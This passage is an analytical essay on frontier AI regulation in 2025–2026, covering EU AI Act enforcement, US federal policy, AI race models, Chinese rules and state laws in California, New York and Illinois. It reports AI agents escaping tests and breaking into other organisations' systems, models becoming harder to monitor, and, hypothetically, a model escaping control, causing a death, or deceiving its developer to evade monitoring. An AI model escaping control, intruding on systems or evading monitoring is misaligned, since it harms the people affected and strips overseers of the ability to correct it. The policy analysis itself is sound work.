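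Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Four months of enforcement

The duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It describes discussions with developers about compliance as its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that a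 package of amendments had meanwhile postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and later. The amendments did not delay the frontier rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are more searching than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests, and that they include extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

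More pointed requests followed in October. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

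A Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but it has moved cautiously. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

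It is also legally uncertain whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned that reading. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have a gap before a model has any customers, which is when loss of control may begin. SB 1047 was clearer, because its security duties would have begun before training and it would have required developers to report a model's unprompted behaviour if that behaviour increased the risk of critical harm.

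The AI Office is also small for the job. Before its powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to give the office the means to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

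Critics of the Act often warn that Europeans will get new models late or never. In the best-known refusal, which came before the frontier rules applied, Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public everywhere, citing the model's ability to find security flaws, and offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June the US government issued an export directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. In none of these cases did a developer hold a model back to meet the Act's four duties. Smaller delays would be hard to see, since a company doesn't have to explain why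 a launch came in May and not March. The Commission also declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### What later lawmakers kept and dropped

CSIS compared SB 1047 with five later state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Stricter provisions appear in fewer of the nine.

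| Provision | SB 1047 | EU Act and Code | Later state bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Part of the Code | Kept in all five |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Annual audit | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Required in Illinois and in Michigan's bill; optional in California, New York and Massachusetts |
| Halting a dangerous model | Ban on release or internal use at unreasonable risk | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | New York removed a ban on release from an early draft |
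| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Duties on compute providers | Required | None | Dropped |

CSIS attributes the agreement partly to the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners taking part everywhere. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped to write the EU Code. The agreement also reflects what companies would accept. Industry opposition helped to remove a requirement for outside evaluation in New York, and California's legislators added one to their next bill and then removed it. Broad agreement on safety frameworks is therefore good evidence that developers find them acceptable, but much weaker evidence that they prevent catastrophes. CSIS calls the common measures a "minimum common denominator" and points out that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was voluntary and that no authority could have compelled it.

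Lawmakers agree much less about which models and harms to cover. California, New York and Massachusetts settled on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations combined with a test of the developer's revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model is not covered. The later American bills define a catastrophe as at least 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, a single death can count as a serious incident, and so can a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment. An attack that shut down a city's water supply for a week without killing anyone would have to be reported under EU rules but might not count as a catastrophe under California's.

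## Speed as US federal policy in 2025, and whether safety rules slow it

While California and the EU were writing duties for frontier developers, the US federal government relied on an executive order, which any later president could revoke. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Over the next fourteen months, his administration issued four documents that made American speed in AI a national goal. All four preceded the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, which led officials to move partway back towards testing models before release.

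### Four federal documents and a failed moratorium

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed that policy. It gave White House advisers 180 days to write a plan.

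Congress meanwhile considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Supporters feared that companies would face conflicting state rules. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in mid-2025. States could therefore keep legislating, and to stop them the administration had to either act without Congress or ask it again.

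The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a "race to achieve global dominance" that the United States must win, as it won the space race. Much of the plan concerns data centres, electricity and getting businesses to use AI. It tells agencies to limit a state's AI funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective, but it also promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

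The plan addresses catastrophic risk more than its tone suggests. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it, to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. The White House reasoned that because American models lead, their dangerous capabilities are a preview of those that foreign adversaries will soon have.

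The plan's firmest safety measure would require any institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. The government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The plan places no comparable duty on AI developers, and its list of national security risks omits loss of control. It does call for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on controlling AI systems, but mainly because unpredictable systems are hard for the military to use.

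People who disagree about regulation liked the testing provisions. Bullock (2025), in the Institute for Law & AI's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed them first among the plan's promising parts. The free-market R Street Institute also approved of them in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the research on interpretability but warned that the funding condition could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. A year later, CSIS found that the administration had given few concrete details about how it would carry out these provisions.

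In December 2025 Trump targeted state AI laws directly with an executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in the Federal Register (2025), objects to "50 different regulatory regimes", to state laws that it says force ideological bias into models, and to states regulating beyond their borders. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so this one relied on other kinds of pressure. The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

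The only state law the order names is Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms rather than catastrophic risk. But the order also tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, which could include laws that make them publish safety frameworks. Trump also asked for a bill that would preempt, or override, state laws. The order exempts state rules on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI from that bill, but does not mention rules on catastrophic risk.

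The White House published the outline of that bill, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) described it as groundwork for a federal standard. The framework would have Congress create no new federal body to write AI rules. It would also bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. Its only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand them and should plan for any dangers in consultation with the developers. If Congress had enacted the outline as written, it would probably have overridden the state laws on frontier developers without replacing them with any federal duty.

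### The case for speed

Trump's officials most prominently justified this policy by pointing to competition with China. The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and to gain economically and militarily. On this view, if the US paused, dangerous capabilities would still appear, but first in a country whose developers American officials can't supervise.

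The officials also thought it was too early to know what to regulate, and that the losses from guessing wrong would be large. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that onerous rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and would favour established companies. The White House hopes that AI will speed up the discovery of drugs and materials. It also calls AI an excellent defensive tool for owners of power grids and other infrastructure, many of whom have little money for security. This is a reason to give many people access to AI, and the plan also encourages open-weight models.

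I think these arguments deserve different weights.

The warning about incumbents does not fit laws on frontier developers well, because most exempt small companies. The point about defence supports giving early access to the people who run power grids and hospitals, which a limited release can do. Uncertain evidence is a good reason not to fix detailed rules too soon, since they can fail as the compute thresholds did when DeepSeek's R1 fell below them. But it is also a reason to require testing and reporting, which produce the missing evidence.

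### Compliance costs and trust

Measured compliance costs for a frontier developer are hard to find. The available figures are estimates, mostly for other kinds of rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two estimates for the EU AI Act, one of up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system and another of as much as €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act, and neither figure separates out the cost of the duties for models with systemic risk.

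The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, considers estimates of compliance costs notoriously unreliable. One of its writers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the work required by a California privacy rule on risk assessments. State officials had estimated 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok gave rough estimates of 400 to 580. In a later piece on the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, AEI accused supporters of AI safety laws of playing down such costs.

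*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document generated with a language model, gives a guess of 2,100 to 2,800 hours of compliance work for the RAISE Act in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year after that. At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000. Even ten times that would be a trivial expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. A rule that delayed a major model by a month would cost far more, and none of these estimates includes delay.

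People who think safety rules and speed are compatible can point out that the rules mostly require what leading companies already do. Phillips-Robins and Singer observed that the big developers were already publishing, though inconsistently, much of the information that the state bills of 2025 required. This is good evidence that light rules cause little delay, but it leaves open whether strict rules would cause more. A rule slows a company mainly when it stops the company from doing something it wanted to do, and legislators had removed most provisions of that kind.

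Another argument that safety rules are compatible with speed is that people adopt technology faster when they trust it. The White House lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk among the reasons hospitals and other large institutions have been slow to use AI. CSIS expects a federal framework to increase trust in American technology abroad. But a hospital that hesitates over a diagnostic tool is probably worried about wrong diagnoses, not bioweapons, so rules on catastrophic risk might do little for its confidence unless a serious accident had already frightened customers away.

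### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the opposite view, that competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety slows it by one unit. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

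In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first may not be worth very much, or because a disaster might damage the wider economy.

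If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Its expected payoff would then be just under *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1.

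With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *s* = 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises *s* to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If the leader instead chose 0.8 with enmity at 0.5, its rival could win with a safety level of just under 0.5. The rival's expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for staying behind, so it would lower its safety level and overtake.

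Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable the teams will be. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
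| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here. Information about rivals' progress does too, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

The model partly supports the federal strategy. The Action Plan calls for tighter export controls on chips, which could lengthen the American lead over China, and a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But what matters is a developer's lead over its nearest competitor. For a leading American developer, that competitor is usually another American developer, which export controls do not slow down.

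Several of the race model's assumptions fail in practice. Real developers release a series of AI models instead of racing to one finish line, and a company in third place can also cause a catastrophe. Safety precautions don't always slow development, and nobody knows the true value of *s* for a given AI model. The race model also leaves out agreements between teams and government penalties for carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged some of these simplifications and suggested adding uncertainty, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

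### Races that continue over time

*To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a race with many rounds. Developers that ignore safety move faster than those that spend resources on safety procedures. In this model, the risk falls only on the developer that takes it, so the model fits a product failure better than a pandemic.

The risk of a shared disaster can give competing firms a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist,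 so whether the firms race or hold back depends on what each expects the other to do.

If profits would grow by 12% a year with both firms at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast, then keeping pace with safety research means giving up about 6 percentage points of growth a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this example, pacing can hold only if the danger of racing is equivalent to at least a 6% annual hazard of disaster. A firm that believes the danger is much smaller will race, even if the public would consider that danger far too high, because the firm counts only its own lost profits.

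Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information, finding that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In a single race, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In a continuing race, firms can also respond to a rival's speeding up by doing the same, and expecting this discourages both from speeding up first. Secrecy weakens that deterrent because a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. The continuing race looks more like the present industry, in which companies release models every few months, so the finding is a decent argument for making developers report what they use internally.

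Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition adds to the danger. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customer service. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, they take 69 months. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with racing and 4.1% under the common rule. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. One lab slowing down alone also lowers the risk much less than a common rule does.

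Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as illustrations, not estimates. Gan also set the strength of competition so that labs would spend half of their computing power on capabilities research. Competition therefore plays a large role in the results partly because Gan assumed that labs race that hard. The comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages. It illustrates that if speed itself creates most of the danger, safety duties that don't reduce speed can remove only part of that danger.

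There is less evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

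When the researchers then explored the data, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent had done so, and this held across their statistical models. The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, was weaker. It was barely statistically significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The experiment is some evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness, but the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it can't show how people would behave if one player's carelessness could ruin both.

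### What China requires of its developers

American restraint might achieve little if Chinese developers would press ahead regardless, but China already regulates the release of models, in some ways more strictly than the United States did in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that since August 2023, companies have had to register public-facing generative models that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and pass a security assessment before release. American developers faced no such federal requirement. But the Chinese assessment mainly checks whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and works reliably, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a weapon.

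Catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy mostly through emergency planning. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated that September, covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models, but is not binding. An October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

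Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 five more signed an updated version that mentions the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". That month the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a safety framework much like the Western ones. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The framework is meant for other developers to adopt, but it doesn't bind them.

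The companies have published little about what their own tests have found. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results. But in November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute reported on fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

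Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophe are underdeveloped. They want regulators to require safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk. It is therefore wrong to claim that China would ignore safety altogether, but its present rules would not reliably stop a dangerous release.

If the American lead is about six months, as Epoch AI's comparison of cyber capability suggests, a six-week delay for testing would use up about a quarter of the lead in released models. It would shorten the lead in development by less, because the company could keep working on its next model while it waited.

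## The California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025 to 2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, California's lawmakers passed a bill that instead required developers to disclose information. Newsom signed that bill, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The three laws share most of their wording.

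*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces the design to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Newsom. Companies choose their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but they must disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and public bodies get some means of checking it. The design responds to what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

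The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it only after the legislature agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the text with one modelled on California's law.

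### Who and what the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

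Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and have few duties under the law. When it released the model, it would have to publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. It would also have to report serious incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can make the changes.

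The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois copied the definition. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
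- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The wording on cyberattacks seems to leave a gap. An attack that shut down a power grid would count if a model acted by itself, but it might not if a criminal directed each step and the model supplied the expertise, because a person was supervising. The definition has no such limit for weapons. The gap is odd because cyberattacks are the form of misuse with the most evidence from real operations.

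### How a company releases a model under these laws

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. New York's law requires a description "in detail".

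None of the laws sets a standard for how good the framework must be. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it doesn't use any.

Suppose a company's framework promises that it won't release a model able to help novices make a biological weapon until experts have tried for 100 hours to defeat the safeguards and failed. The company finds that its new model can give such help, adds safeguards, and has experts attack them for 100 hours without success. It then launches the model and, on the same day, publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under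 its framework. No official has to approve the model or read the report before the launch.

If the company had launched after 60 hours, it would have broken its own framework, and the Attorney General could have sued. But if the framework had promised only "appropriate expert testing", 60 hours might have been enough. The laws therefore give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

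The company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The text doesn't seem to require publication before the next release, so a company could probably lower its standard, launch a model and explain the change up to a month later without breaking the law.

The laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not misrepresent how well they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

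New York and Illinois add a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The requirement resembles a licence in that respect, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. New York's law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and demand further reports, so its requirements could become stricter without new legislation (New York State Senate, 2026).

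### Internal use and whistleblowers

Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is testing. A company can therefore use a new model in its own research for months before it has to publish a transparency report.

For this stage, the laws rely on confidential reports to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California it can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the state agency has to agree. This is more than American developers had to report to any government in 2025. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that made few would have little to report.

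Employees are the other source of information about what happens inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells a manager, the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

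The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but the AI law lets companies choose their own precautions, so a company can create a serious danger without violating it.

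New York's act has no whistleblower section. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's whistleblower section and also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith.

### Reporting a serious incident that happens on a Monday

A hypothetical developer is covered by all three laws and has signed the EU Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers learn that one of its models escaped their control overnight, disabled a hospital's computers and caused a patient's death. All three states count loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a "critical safety incident".

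If a developer discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, California gives it 15 days to report it, until Tuesday 16 March. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

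| What the developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and a patient dies | Tuesday 16 March | 9 a.m., Thursday 4 March | Thursday 11 March |
| More people are in imminent danger | Also by 9 a.m., Tuesday 2 March | Also by 9 a.m., Tuesday 2 March | No separate deadline |
| A model irreversibly disrupts a power grid, with no injuries and under $1 billion in damage | Usually no report | Usually no report | Wednesday 3 March |
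| Thieves copy the model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Saturday 6 March |

Under the state laws, theft of the weights, shown in the last row, is a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury, which is too late for the state to prepare. This may surprise readers of the companies' own frameworks, which treat such theft as one of the main dangers. The grid failure in the third row would become reportable if the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

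The laws also differ on when the reporting period starts. In Illinois it starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California it starts with "discovering" the incident, so a company that had strong evidence on Monday but didn't finish investigating until the following Monday might argue that it had until 23 March. New York's text refers to both a reasonable belief and a determination that an incident has occurred, with no rule for which applies if they come at different times.

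Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting period considerably shorter than California's. Developers shouldn't find it hard to meet, because the first report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and they can amend it later. California's fifteen days seem long, because some software can copy itself in minutes.

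### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

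The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure. If the company has promised in its framework to run tests after every fourfold increase in training compute, the auditor can ask for the training logs and test records and compare the dates. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material departures from the requirements and recommend improvements.

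The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe or whether the framework's thresholds make sense. A company that set its biological threshold far too high and then followed its framework perfectly should pass. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares these auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison seems apt, since an accountant checks whether a company's books are accurate, not whether its business is sound. But accountants have detailed standards to apply. The Illinois act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and few standards or practices for AI safety are generally accepted yet.

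The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General can ask for the report, but the text appears to let the developer redact their copy too. The local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that some of these terms came from amendments that addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency.

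From 2028, an outside auditor will look at the developer's records, though the developer will still pick and pay the auditor. Even this limited audit is better than companies checking only themselves.

### Penalties and start dates

News reports and law firms have given different start dates for these laws, partly because the Illinois duties begin at different times. Rewind 93.5 reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date to 2028. The framework and audit duties do begin then, but the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its incident section has no later date. California's SB 53 doesn't include a start date, and Goodwin (2025), a law firm, gives it as 1 January 2026.

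| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
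| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are small for the companies concerned. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million even for a company with a turnover of $500 million. The bad publicity from a lawsuit and the documents it brought out would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

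### The record since January 2026

Only California's law has taken effect, and it has been in force for just eleven months. Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish, but not the incident reports, internal-use summaries or employee complaints, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law. The public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any, until the Office of Emergency Services produces its first anonymised summary in 2027.

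The best-known alleged breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't needed in this case, according to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*, an automated news summary. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's argument that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Ziosi and colleagues' November summary of the law's first year mentions no enforcement action, though there could be an undisclosed investigation.

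I don't think outsiders can settle who was right. But because OpenAI had to publish its framework, a small nonprofit could compare a release with the company's promises and make a specific legal accusation. In 2023, it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. Any lawsuit would still depend on the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite.

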